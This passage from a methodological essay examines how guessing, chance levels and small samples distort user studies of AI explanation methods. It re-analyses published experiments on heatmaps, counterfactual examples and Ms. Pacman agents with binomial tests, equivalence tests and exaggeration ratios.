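The practice round shows how easily early guesses can hide an effect. Baer and colleagues tracked each group's running average over the 20 practice curves. With fully correct heatmaps, it was reliably above chance from the seventh curve on. With 85-percent-correct heatmaps, the confidence interval included 50 percent throughout, partly because a running average includes answers given before anyone could have learned anything. In the test that followed, the same group scored 62.5 percent, an average that 51 people would almost never reach by guessing. Someone with only the practice data might have concluded that these heatmaps taught people nothing.

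### Predicting well and naming the rule

Of the 23 people who scored at least 80 percent with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule afterwards, 9 named a wrong one, and 2 named none. Luck is unlikely to explain the scores of the 11 who did not name the right rule. Someone guessing on 20 two-option questions reaches 80 percent only about once in 170 attempts, so guessing should account for at most one of the high scores in this group.

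They must have learned something that worked. They may have learned to link the highlighted shape to the class without being able to put the link into words. Some may also have described the right pattern too vaguely to get credit. Two people coded the answers independently and at first disagreed on 27 of the 200.

About 45 percent of this group therefore understood the AI if understanding means predicting its output, and 27 percent if it means being able to say what the AI looks for. In the know-or-guess model, only prediction counts as knowing.

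Participants were poor judges of whether they understood the AI. Of those shown heatmaps that were 70 percent correct, 40 percent agreed that they understood how the AI works, as did 37 percent of those shown heatmaps that were 55 percent correct. Yet nobody in either condition scored above 75 percent, and only 6 of the 98 named the right rule.

### When two groups do not differ significantly

When guessing shrinks a difference and adds noise, a small study will often fail to find the difference. The researcher then reports "no significant difference", and readers tend to remember that the explanations were equally good. Two studies of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards, show how much those two statements can differ.

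Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) compared two ways of generating counterfactual examples, which were altered game situations in which an agent would have acted differently. Their own method, RACCER, looks for situations that the agent can reach quickly and reliably. The older method, GANterfactual-RL, generates them with a neural network. Participants studied two agents that had to shoot a dragon on a small grid. One agent walked around walls to keep costs down, and the other chopped through them to save time. Participants then said which agent they would choose to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. With two agents to choose from, the chance level was 50 percent.

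The 63 people who saw RACCER's examples chose correctly 53.17 percent of the time, and the 58 who saw the older method's examples did so 58.62 percent of the time. The p-value was 0.6509, and Gajcin and Dusparic concluded that RACCER did not help people tell the agents apart any better than the older method did.

The percentages match 67 right answers out of 126 and 68 out of 116. If all the answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would run from about 44 to 62 percent for RACCER and from 50 to 68 percent for the older method. Both include 50 percent, so it is unclear whether either group had learned which agent was which. The interval for the difference runs from 18 points worse with RACCER to 7 points better. The task had two options, so the interval for the difference in knowing share is twice as wide, from 36 points worse to 14 points better.

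Even these intervals are too narrow. The two questions were mirror images, so a participant who had mixed up the agents would probably get both wrong. If every participant got either both right or both wrong, the difference could be anything from 23 points worse to 12 points better. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer RACCER for this purpose, but it can't show that the two methods work equally well.

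The same people also predicted the agents' actions, and the RACCER group did better, with 76.19 percent right against 70.94 percent. This 5.3-point gap was nearly the same size as the 5.5-point gap in choosing agents, but its p-value was 0.0185. Each person predicted 20 actions but answered only two questions about which agent to choose. That difference in the amount of data could by itself explain why only one gap was significant.

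### A null result without a known chance level

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) studied explanations of car crashes in a driving simulator. One group saw which of the car's recent actions could have been changed and what the car should have done instead. The other saw only which action could have been changed. Participants then looked at new crashes without explanations and said which action to change and how to prevent the crash.

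| Task | Action and alternative shown | Action only shown |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Correct the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Gajcin and Dusparic rejected their hypothesis that the fuller explanations help people diagnose and correct failures, based on these results. They gave no confidence intervals for the scores. The study had 60 participants and nine usable questions, and the percentages fit two groups of 30. If the answers were independent, the confidence interval for the difference in identifying the action would run from 8 points worse with the fuller explanations to 9 points better. For correcting the failure, it would run from 8 points worse to 5 points better. Answers by the same person are usually similar, so the true intervals are wider.

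The near-tie in identifying the action is less informative than it looks. Gajcin and Dusparic made the shorter explanations with the same method but left out the alternative action, so both groups saw the same kind of information about which action to change. There was little reason to expect a difference on that task. Only the task of correcting the failure tested what the fuller explanations added.

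The meaning of the scores on that task depends on the chance level, which the paper does not give. The method covered the last five steps before a crash, with five possible actions for the car at each step. If participants only had to pick the right action out of five, uniform guessing would give 20 percent. Both groups scored slightly below that, so there may have been no understanding in either group to compare. If they had to find both the right step and the right alternative among the four other actions, guessing would give one in 20, or 5 percent. In that case both groups had learned something, and their similar scores are some evidence that they learned similar amounts from the two explanations.

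The group with the fuller explanations also reported significantly more confidence in their understanding. Gajcin and Dusparic worry that the explanations gave people false confidence. That may be true, but only if understanding did not improve, and the study provides only weak evidence of this because it could have missed an improvement of 5 points or more.

### Testing whether a difference is small

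Researchers can test directly whether two explanations are about equally good, but they must first choose a margin, the largest difference they would be willing to ignore. An **equivalence test** checks whether the data rule out differences larger than the margin in both directions. A **non-inferiority test** checks only whether the data rule out that one explanation is worse than the other by the margin or more. At the usual 5 percent level, two explanations pass an equivalence test if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin in both directions. A non-inferiority test requires only that the unfavourable end of the interval lie within the margin.

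Baer and colleagues set a margin of 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 questions, and ran a non-inferiority test alongside an ordinary significance test for every comparison. They call a significant drop a meaningful reduction if they can't rule out a drop of 10 points or more, and small but detectable if they can. When there is no significant drop, they report no meaningful difference if they can rule out a drop that large, and call the comparison inconclusive if they can't.

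Three of the five comparisons showed meaningful reductions: 100 versus 70 percent correctness, 100 versus 55, and 85 versus 70. The comparison of 100 and 85 percent showed a drop of 6.6 points but was inconclusive. Its non-inferiority test had a p-value of 0.206, so the result was consistent with a true drop of 10 points.

The remaining comparison, between 70 and 55 percent, was judged to show "no meaningful difference". Accuracy fell by 1.9 points, and the test ruled out a drop of 10 points with a p-value of 0.001. But people with 70-percent-correct heatmaps averaged only 54.4 percent, so the other group would have had to score about 44 percent to do 10 points worse. That is well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Scores so close to chance have almost no room to fall, however much worse the explanation gets, which is known as a floor effect. With a margin of 5 points, the same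 data would have been inconclusive, with a p-value of about 0.12.

Baer and colleagues read the flat stretch as a sign of a threshold below which further errors in a heatmap make no difference. The flat stretch is good evidence that people understood very little in either condition, but weaker evidence that the two heatmaps were equally uninformative, because a more sensitive task might have revealed a difference between them.

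A margin set in raw accuracy also allows a larger difference in knowing share than its size suggests. Ten points of accuracy on a two-option task correspond to 20 points of knowing share, about half of what the group with fully correct heatmaps had learned. A researcher willing to ignore a 10-point difference in knowing share needs an accuracy margin of 5 points with two options or 7.5 points with four, and a study large enough to test against that margin.

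An equivalence test with a 10-point margin would be inconclusive for the RACCER study's question about choosing agents, because the 90 percent interval extends to 16 points worse. The ACTER study's crash-correction scores would pass the test if the answers were independent, and would probably still pass after a moderate allowance for clustering. But if the chance level was 5 percent, the people who saw only which action to change scored just 13.5 points above chance, so people given another explanation could have learned only about a quarter as much and still scored within 10 points of them.

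## How guessing makes an explanation look better than it is

Suppose everyone in two groups of 12 guesses the answer to a single question about the delivery robot, choosing from four routes. The groups' scores will differ by 25 percentage points or more about 24 percent of the time, because a gap that large takes only three more lucky guesses in one group than in the other. If everyone guessed on ten questions, and all the guesses were independent, it would appear only about once in 100,000 studies.

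Some participants will also score well by luck. In the running example, with ten questions each, a guesser has about a 2 percent chance of getting six or more right. If all 40 participants guess, there is about a 55 percent chance that at least one of them does so, and the best score will be five or higher in 96 percent of such studies. A researcher looking for a participant who understood the robot will therefore usually find someone who seems to have done so, and that person may even give a plausible account of how the explanation helped.

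### Significant results exaggerate

If two explanations are equally good, luck produces a statistically significant difference only about one time in 20. If they really do differ, luck can still inflate the measured difference, and in a small study any significant difference is almost certainly larger than the true one.

Suppose 40 people each answer one question, 20 with explanation A and 20 with explanation B, and the true accuracies are 55 percent with A and 40 percent with B. The observed gap has a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/20 + 0.40 × 0.60/20), or 15.6 points, so it will typically miss the true gap of 15 points by about that much. In the usual normal approximation, a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 31 points. Any significant advantage the study finds for A will therefore be at least double the true one. The study will find a significant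 difference in either direction only about 16 percent of the time.

In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) recommend calculating two more quantities for a study like this. The **exaggeration ratio** is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The **Type S error rate** is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction (S stands for sign). The table applies their approach to four versions of the robot study, each with 20 people per group. The figures are approximate.

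| Questions per person and kind of learning | True gap (points) | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 5 | 6% | 31 | 37 |
| One question | 15 | 16% | 31 | 39 |
| Ten questions, some people learn everything and the rest nothing | 15 | 26% | 22 | 29 |
| Ten questions, everyone in a group learns the same amount | 15 | 98% | 7 | 15 |

When each participant answers one question and the true gap is 15 points, the exaggeration ratio is about 2.6, and about 1 percent of significant results favour the wrong explanation. If the true gap is only 5 points, the ratio is above 7, and 18 percent of significant results favour the wrong explanation. Asking each participant ten questions removes the exaggeration if everyone learns equally from an explanation, but much of it remains if a few people learn everything. The heatmap experiment by Baer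 and colleagues suggests that learning can be close to this second pattern.

Exaggeration depends on statistical power, not on the number of participants as such. Gelman and Carlin calculate an exaggeration ratio of only 1.12 at 80 percent power, and find that problems start below about 50 percent. In one of their examples, a survey of 2,972 people, 56 percent of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48 percent for other parents (p = 0.015). Known factors rarely change the sex ratio of births by more than a percentage point or two. If the true difference was one point, a significant result from this survey would overstate it about eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19 percent of the time.

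Checking whether a study's result is inflated requires a plausible value for the true effect from outside the study. The study's own estimate can't be used because it may itself be inflated. There is little outside evidence for AI explanations, but a reader can still compute the smallest gap that could have reached significance. If that gap is larger than any benefit the explanation could plausibly have, a significant result is poor evidence of the size of the benefit.

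Lakens, Toffalini, Altoè and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, accept that selecting significant results inflates effects, but they would rather report the smallest significant effect, or an estimate corrected for the selection, than an exaggeration ratio. An earlier version of their criticism appeared on Lakens's blog as *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"* (2025). Gelman replied under the post that he still recommends regular use of both the ratio and the Type S error rate, and that he increasingly finds them useful for understanding all estimates, not only significant ones. For the robot study with one question each, the disagreement hardly matters, because a threshold of 31 points and a ratio of 2.6 are both reasons to distrust the size of a significant gap.

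### Reporting the best of many

Researchers rarely make just one comparison. They may test several types of explanation, several kinds of participant and several questions, and then write mainly about whatever worked best.

If five groups of 12 people each see a different explanation and everyone guesses on one four-option question, the best group will score about 40 percent on average and the worst about 11 percent. A researcher could then report a gap of nearly 30 points between explanations that taught participants nothing. Choosing among questions has a similar effect. If two groups of 12 see different explanations, A and B, and guess on ten such questions, there is about a 71 percent chance that group A will score at least 25 points higher than group B on at least one question. The researcher might then use that question as an example of how explanation A helps.

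von Hippel and Schuetze (2025), in *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects*, show the same problem in a comparison of 92 teacher training programmes in Texas. Seven programmes differed significantly from the average in how well their graduates' pupils did in reading. But with 92 tests at the 5 percent level, four or five would have come out significant even if the programmes had all been equally good. Only about a quarter of the variance in the programmes' results reflected real differences, and the rest was noise.

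The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by that number, the next smallest by one less, and so on. It detects more real effects with the same protection against false ones. After either correction, the strongest result among the 92 programmes had a p-value of 0.055 and no other came close. Von Hippel and Schuetze also recommend shrinking estimates towards the average, with noisier estimates shrunk more, because the highest estimate in a set is usually high partly by luck.

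Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on two kinds of data with two kinds of simulation task. This allows 20 comparisons, so one would be significant on average even if none of the methods helped. Two were significant, and the stronger was the 11.3-point gain from LIME on the census data. Its margin of 8.8 points implies a p-value of about 0.012, which rises to 0.24 when multiplied by 20 to correct for the number of comparisons. LIME may still have helped, but the result is weaker than it looks on its own. Readers can make this correction only because Hase and Bansal also published the results for the methods that did not help.

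Researchers are especially tempted to search through subgroups after a disappointing overall result, when they notice, for example, that the explanation seemed to help people who play video games. von Hippel and Schuetze call this "no-but" heterogeneity, meaning that no, the treatment does not work, but it works for some people. If the average effect is near zero, either few people benefit, or they benefit only a little, or the explanation harms others. If an explanation raises the scores of half the participants by 20 points but has no effect on average, it must lower the other half's scores by 20 points, and the researcher would have to explain why.

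Comparing significance between subgroups adds another error. Suppose explanation A raises gamers' scores by 20 points, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 39, and other people's scores by 12 points, with an interval from −7 to 31. Only the effect for gamers is significant, but the difference between the two effects is 8 points, give or take about 27, so the study provides no real evidence that gamers benefit more.

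Claims that an effect depends on another factor often fail to replicate. In four large replication projects that von Hippel and Schuetze review, about half of the average effects replicated, but only one in five of these conditional effects did. A review of clinical trials found 117 subgroup effects reported in study abstracts. Other researchers had tried to replicate five of them, and all five failed.

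### Better than a misleading explanation

An explanation can also look better than the others in a study, without luck or selection, if the others make people do worse than they would by guessing. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested three ways of choosing videos to show how an agent behaves. The agent had learned to reach a goal in a small four-room grid when it started in the top-left room, but it usually failed when it started in the room used in the test.

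Every participant watched ten videos. One group saw randomly chosen runs, and another saw "critical" runs, which contained moments when the agent was most certain what to do. Both sets of runs started in the room where the agent had trained, and neither showed the test room. The third group saw what Frost and colleagues call counterfactual trajectories, in which another program first steered the agent to different parts of the grid and then let the agent take over. These videos showed the agent in the test room.

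In the first task, participants saw the agent in the test room and picked which of three videos showed its actual next moves. In the second, they predicted whether the agent would succeed from various starting points. Each person answered ten questions.

| Videos shown | Picking the agent's behaviour, three options | People | Predicting success, two options | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4.0% | 10 | 63.2% | 19 |
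| Critical runs | 14.6% | 10 | 64.1% | 17 |
| Counterfactual runs | 36.4% | 10 | 69.0% | 21 |

On the first task, the counterfactual group did significantly better than both other groups in a one-sided test. But it scored only 3 points above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing uniformly among three options. Ten people who each guessed independently on ten questions would together do at least that well about 30 percent of the time.

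Ten people guessing at random would almost never average as low as 4 percent, so the other groups' low scores were not bad luck. One of the two wrong videos always showed an agent that reached the goal, and people who had just watched ten runs from the room where the agent was good would naturally choose it. Anyone who always chose it would score zero. If the remaining answers were uniform guesses, this choice would account for about 88 percent of the answers after random runs and 56 percent after critical runs. Frost and colleagues noticed that many of their participants thought this way, assuming that an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

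The experiment is therefore good evidence that the counterfactual videos misled people less than the other videos did, but weak evidence that they helped anyone understand the agent. Frost and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, where they call the score "only marginally above random guessing" and the findings mixed. In their list of contributions, however, they claim increased understanding.

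The score does not rule out understanding either. If four of the ten people had worked out how the agent behaves and the other six had always chosen the successful run, the average would have been 40 percent. If everyone had guessed, it would have been about 33 percent. It would be easy to tell these two cases apart from individual scores, but not from the average.

To find out whether the counterfactual videos helped, Frost and colleagues would have needed a group that saw no videos. People in that group might have expected a trained agent to succeed and so scored well below 33 percent, like the people who saw the other videos. That would mean the counterfactual videos corrected a false expectation. But if people in that group had guessed and scored about 33 percent, it would mean the other videos did harm and the counterfactual ones did almost nothing.

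The three groups did not differ significantly on the second task. If the answers were independent, the interval for the effect of counterfactual videos compared with random ones ran from about 3 points worse to 15 points better. The task used two agents, and each could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, a participant who always predicted failure would have scored 75 percent, more than any of the groups. All three scores look respectable when compared instead with the 50 percent expected from coin flips.

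### When an explanation seems to work only on some questions

Researchers often want to know whether an explanation helps more on some questions than on others, or helps some people more than others, which statisticians call an **interaction**. Scores near chance can create a misleading interaction, because understanding may grow a good deal before answers improve.

Suppose the robot follows three rules: it avoids crowds, saves time and stays away from stairs. Each participant has a 40 percent chance of knowing any given rule after seeing explanation A, and a 20 percent chance after seeing explanation B. Simple questions require one rule. Hard questions require all three, and participants who don't know all three guess among four routes. If knowing one rule doesn't change the chance of knowing another, the chance of knowing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, with explanation A and 0.2³, or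 0.8 percent, with explanation B.

| Measure | Simple questions, B and A | Hard questions, B and A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of knowing a given rule | 20% and 40% | 20% and 40% |
| Share of answers known | 20% and 40% | 0.8% and 6.4% |
| Raw accuracy | 40% and 55% | 25.6% and 29.8% |

Explanation A has the same advantage in knowledge of the rules on both kinds of question, but its advantage in raw accuracy is 15 points on simple questions and 4 on hard ones. If all answers were independent, a study with twenty people per group and five questions of each kind would detect the first difference about 57 percent of the time and the second about 10 percent. The researcher could easily conclude that explanation A works only for simple questions.

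Another researcher could draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. Explanation A doubles the share of simple answers that people know and multiplies the share of hard ones by eight, so in relative terms it helps more with hard questions. This ambiguity is present even without guessing. But guessing raises the lowest expected score from 0 to 25 percent, shrinks the gain on hard questions further and makes it hard to distinguish from noise.

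An explanation can also appear to work only for experts even though it taught novices just as much about the rules. Suppose it raises experts' chance of knowing each rule from 60 to 80 percent and novices' chance from 20 to 40 percent. On the hard questions, experts' accuracy rises from 41 to 63 percent, while novices' accuracy rises by only 4 percentage points.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the general argument for memory research. In his hypothetical experiment, people's recall dropped more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another, which suggests faster forgetting. But researchers care about the information in memory, and nobody knew exactly how it translates into correct answers. Loftus drew four curves that could connect the two. With two of them, forgetting was faster in the condition where recall dropped more. With the third it was equally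 fast in both conditions, and with the fourth it was slower in the condition where recall dropped more.

An interaction of this kind is **removable**, meaning that stretching or squeezing the scale in some way can make it disappear without changing the order of the scores. If explanation A beats explanation B on simple questions but loses to it on hard ones, no such rescaling can remove the interaction, because it would have to reverse the order of two scores. A crossover like this is therefore much stronger evidence that an explanation works differently on different questions, provided it is not due to chance.

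Researchers tend to look for the problem only when scores are visibly stuck at the top or bottom. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) point out that floor and ceiling effects are just the most obvious form of the problem, which can arise anywhere on a scale that is not proportional to what it measures. They also examined citations, textbooks and published articles, along with questionnaire responses, and found that experimental psychologists were mostly unaware of the problem more than thirty years after Loftus's article.

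Sometimes the interaction in the scores is what matters. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan imagine a mentoring programme that lowers the share of employees who quit from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote workers and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among those on site. The relative reduction is larger for remote workers (76 percent versus 30 percent), but a company that wants to keep as many employees as possible should mentor the people on site. Likewise, someone who has to predict the robot's route in hard cases gains little from explanation A, however much it taught them about the rules, but it would be a mistake to infer from the small gain that they learned little.

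Choosing a better statistical model solves part of the problem. *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) shows that fitting straight lines to right-or-wrong outcomes produces many false interactions, especially when the average is far from 50 percent. It cites a study of depression that found an interaction between genes and trauma with a straight-line model but not with logistic regression, which models the log of the odds.

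Ordinary logistic regression assumes that accuracy can fall to zero instead of levelling off at chance. In the example with the three rules, the log odds of a correct answer rise by 0.61 on simple questions and by only 0.21 on hard ones, so the misleading interaction still appears. A model with a floor at chance would account for the guessing, but it could not show that hard questions require three rules.

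Studies of AI explanations test for such interactions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an online experiment with 316 valid responses. The analysis used a model that let the effects on accuracy differ by type of explanation, way of interacting with it and category of question. The model also allowed for differences between participants and between questions, which is good practice. But if scores in one category of question were close to chance, a smaller effect in that category would not show that people had learned less about it. The sample size calculation assumed a medium-sized effect, but von Hippel and Schuetze document that interactions in psychology are typically much smaller.

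### The case for small exploratory studies

A small study is often better than no study, which is the usual alternative. Suh and colleagues cite a survey in which 17 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included no user testing. Ten participants can be enough to reveal that a question is confusing, that a video hides the important moment or that people take an agent's success for granted. Frost and colleagues learned the last of these from a small study, and that finding may be more useful to other researchers than the ranking of their three methods.

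The usual complaint is that researchers treat such studies as hypothesis tests. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, and as few as three in purely quantitative studies. The review considers these samples too small for meaningful conclusions and advises against using small quantitative studies to test hypotheses. That advice is somewhat too strict, since an effect that nearly everyone shows can be clear with 20 people, as the last row of the first table above suggests. But it is fair for most comparisons between two reasonable explanations.

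Researchers running an exploratory study can reasonably accept wide intervals and try many things. But calling a study exploratory does not justify leaving out the explanations, questions or subgroups that showed no effect, because readers need to know how many results could have looked good by chance. It also does not justify describing the best-scoring explanation as effective, or using its observed advantage as the expected effect when planning the next study. Gelman and Carlin warn that planning this way leads to studies that are too small.

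The chosen explanation needs to be tested again with new participants. In the example with five groups of guessers, the best group averaged about 40 percent, but a new group that saw the same explanation would average about 25 percent.

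## How to tell whether participants were guessing

A correct answer looks the same whether the participant knew it or guessed it. But researchers can calculate how often guessing would produce a given score and compare this with the observed scores. The standard test is the exact binomial test.

### The exact binomial test

Suppose one participant in the delivery-robot study gets six of the ten questions right. The test starts from the assumption that this person guessed uniformly among the four routes every time. The probability of exactly x right answers in n such guesses is

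P(x) = C(n, x) × gˣ × (1 − g)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where g is the chance level and C(n, x) is the number of ways to pick x questions out of n. For six right answers, this is 210 × 0.25⁶ × 0.75⁴, or 1.6 percent. Scores of seven to ten would be even harder to explain by guessing, so the test adds their probabilities too. The total is 2.0 percent, which makes the p-value 0.02. For five right answers it would be 0.08. A person therefore needs six right answers out of ten to do significantly better than guessing at the 5 percent level.

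This version of the test is one-sided because it counts only high scores. A two-sided test also counts equally unlikely low scores and is better if an explanation might mislead people.

To get a 95 percent confidence interval, the researcher repeats the calculation for other success rates and finds the two at which a score of six becomes surprising. Someone with a 26.2 percent chance of success on each question would get six or more right only 2.5 percent of the time, and someone with an 87.8 percent chance would get six or fewer right just as rarely. The interval therefore runs from 26 to 88 percent, which excludes 25 percent but is so wide that this person may have understood almost nothing or almost everything.

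The test also misses many participants who know some of the answers. A participant who knows four of the ten answers and guesses the rest gets at least six right only about 47 percent of the time. For one who knows two, the figure is about 11 percent.

### From one person to a group

Suppose the twenty people who saw explanation B give 64 right answers out of 200, or 32 percent. Guessing would produce 50 right answers on average. The same test, with n = 200, gives a p-value of about 0.016 and an interval from 26 to 39 percent.

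This calculation pools all 200 answers and treats them as independent. If everyone guesses at random, the answers are independent, because one lucky guess does not make the next one more likely. The result is therefore good evidence that not all twenty people were guessing. But researchers usually want to claim that people who see explanation B will beat chance on average, and the pooled test overstates the certainty of that claim.

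Suppose two of the twenty worked out how the robot chooses its routes and got all 20 of their answers right, while the other eighteen guessed and got 44 of 180 right. The total is still 64. Another group of twenty might easily include nobody who works it out, or four people who do. If the researcher treats each person's score as a single data point, the p-value rises to about 0.13 and the interval widens to between 19 and 45 percent.

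Participants can also give similar answers to the same question, for example when most of them favour short routes. The group's score then depends partly on which ten questions the researcher wrote.

A mixed-effects logistic model allows for both kinds of clustering. It describes the log odds that person i answers question j correctly as

log odds = β + uᵢ + wⱼ,

where β is the level for a typical person on a typical question, uᵢ is how far person i is above or below that level, and wⱼ is how much easier or harder question j is than usual. The model assumes that the u's and w's each come from a bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates how wide the two curves are. Statisticians call these terms random effects. The wider the curves, the more the result could change with other people or other questions, and the more uncertain β becomes. To compare two explanations, the researcher adds a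 term for the condition and tests whether it differs from zero.

For this model, statistical software normally tests whether β is zero, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50 percent. With four options, guessing corresponds to log odds of ln(0.25/0.75), or −1.10, so a researcher testing a group against chance has to compare β with −1.10 instead.

The model also fits poorly when a few people learn everything and the rest learn nothing, because the two groups do not form a bell curve. This may have happened in the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues. In the example above, the typical person guesses, so β could be close to chance even though two people understood the robot perfectly. Ten questions also provide little data for estimating how much questions differ.

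Sometimes a researcher only wants to know whether everyone in the sample was guessing. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* (Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. They come from research on unconscious perception, where researchers need to show that participants did not see a briefly flashed image. If everyone guesses, luck alone determines how much the scores vary, so researchers can calculate that variation without estimating it from the data. One test uses the calculated variation to compare the group's average with chance. The other adds up each person's squared distance from the chance score, so it also detects groups in which some people score well above chance and others well below.

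Lublinsky and colleagues simulated such mixed groups. A combination of the two tests detected nearly all of them, while a t-test and a mixed-effects model detected almost none. An explanation could produce a mixed group by teaching some people the right rule and others its opposite, so a significant result from the combined tests would not show that the explanation helps people on average.

### Four explanations of Ms. Pacman

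The Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues is a good test case because its data are unusually complete. The researchers trained four agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of the 100 participants saw four types of explanation and answered four questions about each, picking the agent's goal from these four goals.

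The four explanations were a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation, a text and chart summarising the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps, a description in words of the agent's next action, and a heatmap. *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) also reports how many times participants chose each goal for each agent. The percentages below come from these counts and differ slightly from some of the published averages.

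Someone who guesses at random on four questions with four options each has a 32 percent chance (0.75⁴) of getting none right. Out of 100 guessers, about 68 should get at least one right, and about 5 should get three or four right.

| Explanation | People with none right | One or two right | Three or four right | Right answers out of 400 | 95% interval, answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from guessing | 32 | 63 | 5 | 100 | – |
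| Video | 9 | 47 | 44 | 213 | 48–58% |
| Reward summary | 13 | 78 | 9 | 140 | 30–40% |
| Next action | 28 | 64 | 8 | 115 | 24–33% |
| Heatmap | 33 | 62 | 5 | 91 | 19–27% |

With the heatmap, the number of people who got each score is almost exactly what guessing predicts. With the video, 44 people got three or four questions right, about nine times as many as guessing predicts. But four questions are too few to identify individual guessers. Three right answers have a p-value of 0.051, so only a perfect score would count as significant.

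The next-action descriptions are borderline. Their 115 right answers have a one-sided p-value of 0.049, but the two-sided value is about 0.09. The one-sided value also rises above 0.05 if each person counts as a single data point, and it would be about 0.19 after correcting for testing four explanations. Eight people got three or more right, which would happen by luck about one time in seven.

The reward summaries are more surprising because guessing is unlikely to explain their results, yet Towers and colleagues write in their abstract that only one explanation, the video, achieved "greater than random accuracy for the tested goals". If participants had guessed all 400 answers, they would have gotten 140 or more right only about one time in 190,000. Clustering by person does not explain the result either, because the average is still about four standard errors above 25 percent if each person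 counts once.

They resolve the contradiction in their discussion section, where they write, correctly, that only the video was significantly above random "for all agent goals". With the reward summaries, participants were right 50 percent of the time about the agent that was trying to lose a life (51 of 101 answers), but only 30 percent of the time about the other three agents (89 of 299). The agent trying to lose a life was the only one that expected negative rewards, so participants could identify it from a minus sign.

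That one clue can also explain the 30 percent. When the agent had one of the other three goals, participants chose "lose a life" only 24 times in 299, so they had mostly ruled it out. Guessing at random among the other three goals would have made about 92 of the remaining 275 answers right, and participants got 89 right. Many people therefore learned from the reward summaries to tell one agent from the rest, and probably learned little else. This would also explain why few people got nothing right and few got three or more.

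### Favourite answers

Response bias, the habit of favouring some answers whatever the question, hardly affects the total scores in this study, because each goal was the right answer about equally often. But it can strongly affect the accuracy for a single goal. With the next-action descriptions, participants chose "survive" 144 times out of 400, so the chance level for that goal is 36 percent rather than 25. They would have been right about the surviving agent that often even if their choices were unrelated to the agent's goal.

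The table compares accuracy for each goal with the share of all answers that went to that goal.

| Agent's goal | Reward summary: accuracy | Reward summary: share of all answers | Next action: accuracy | Next action: share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 31% | 28% | 25% | 28% |
| Eat pills and ghosts | 32% | 27% | 18% | 15% |
| Survive | 26% | 27% | 46% | 36% |
| Lose a life | 50% | 19% | 26% | 22% |

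Towers and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.5 percent for the surviving agent with next-action descriptions, significantly higher than for the other three agents. If guessing gives 25 percent accuracy, a score this high would occur by luck less than once in 200,000 studies. If guessing gives 36 percent, it would occur about once in 85 studies, before correcting for having examined four goals.

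The wrong answers weaken the result further. Participants chose "survive" for 46 percent of the questions about the surviving agent and 40 percent of those about the dot-eating agent, so they could barely tell the two apart. One possible reason, according to Towers, is that agents with different goals often had the same best action, and these two agents shared one most often. Another is that people may prefer to believe that an agent wants to stay alive.

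A similar check casts doubt on a claim about the heatmaps. The most popular answer was wrong for each of the four agents, and Towers and colleagues conclude that participants consistently mistook one goal for another. But if people choose at random, the right answer has about a one in four chance of being the most popular for any one agent, so the most popular answer will be wrong for all four about 32 percent of the time. A chi-squared test on all 16 combinations of actual and chosen goal gives a p-value of about 0.2, assuming the answers were independent. The heatmaps may have misled people, but the data look much like random choice.

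### Confidence, response time and practice

A researcher who counted only unconfident answers as guesses would have missed many guesses. With the video, more confident answers were generally more accurate, from 31 percent right for "unconfident" answers to 60 percent for "very confident" ones, although four of the five "very unconfident" answers were also right. With the heatmaps, however, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and 24 percent of those were right. With the next-action descriptions, they were confident or very confident in 220 answers and got 28 percent of them right.

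Towers and colleagues also report that, for the next-action descriptions, accuracy fell as confidence rose. The trend depends almost entirely on the two extremes, where participants got 5 of 9 very unconfident answers right (55.6 percent) and 10 of 48 very confident ones (20.8 percent). At the three levels in between, accuracy was between 28.6 and 29.7 percent.

Response times can reveal people who click through without reading. Across the whole survey, participants who took longer tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.325. For 100 people, a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.001, although Towers and colleagues call it weak and write that slower participants were not significantly more accurate. Some fast participants may well have been guessing, but slower ones may have found the task more interesting. The study had no attention checks after the opening comprehension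 questions, and Towers and colleagues say they would add some next time.

Response times were less useful within each explanation type. Times for right and wrong answers differed significantly only for the next-action descriptions (p = 0.029), and that difference is not significant after correcting for four tests. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because people take longer on hard questions and also get them wrong more often.

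A third sign is improvement with practice. Someone who guesses on every question will not get better, so rising accuracy suggests that people are learning something. Flat accuracy is ambiguous, because people who understood the explanation from the start would not improve either. Towers sensibly plots accuracy by the position of the question in the survey. But each explanation has only four positions with 100 answers each, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and only a steep rise would stand out.

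### Ninety percent of participants above chance

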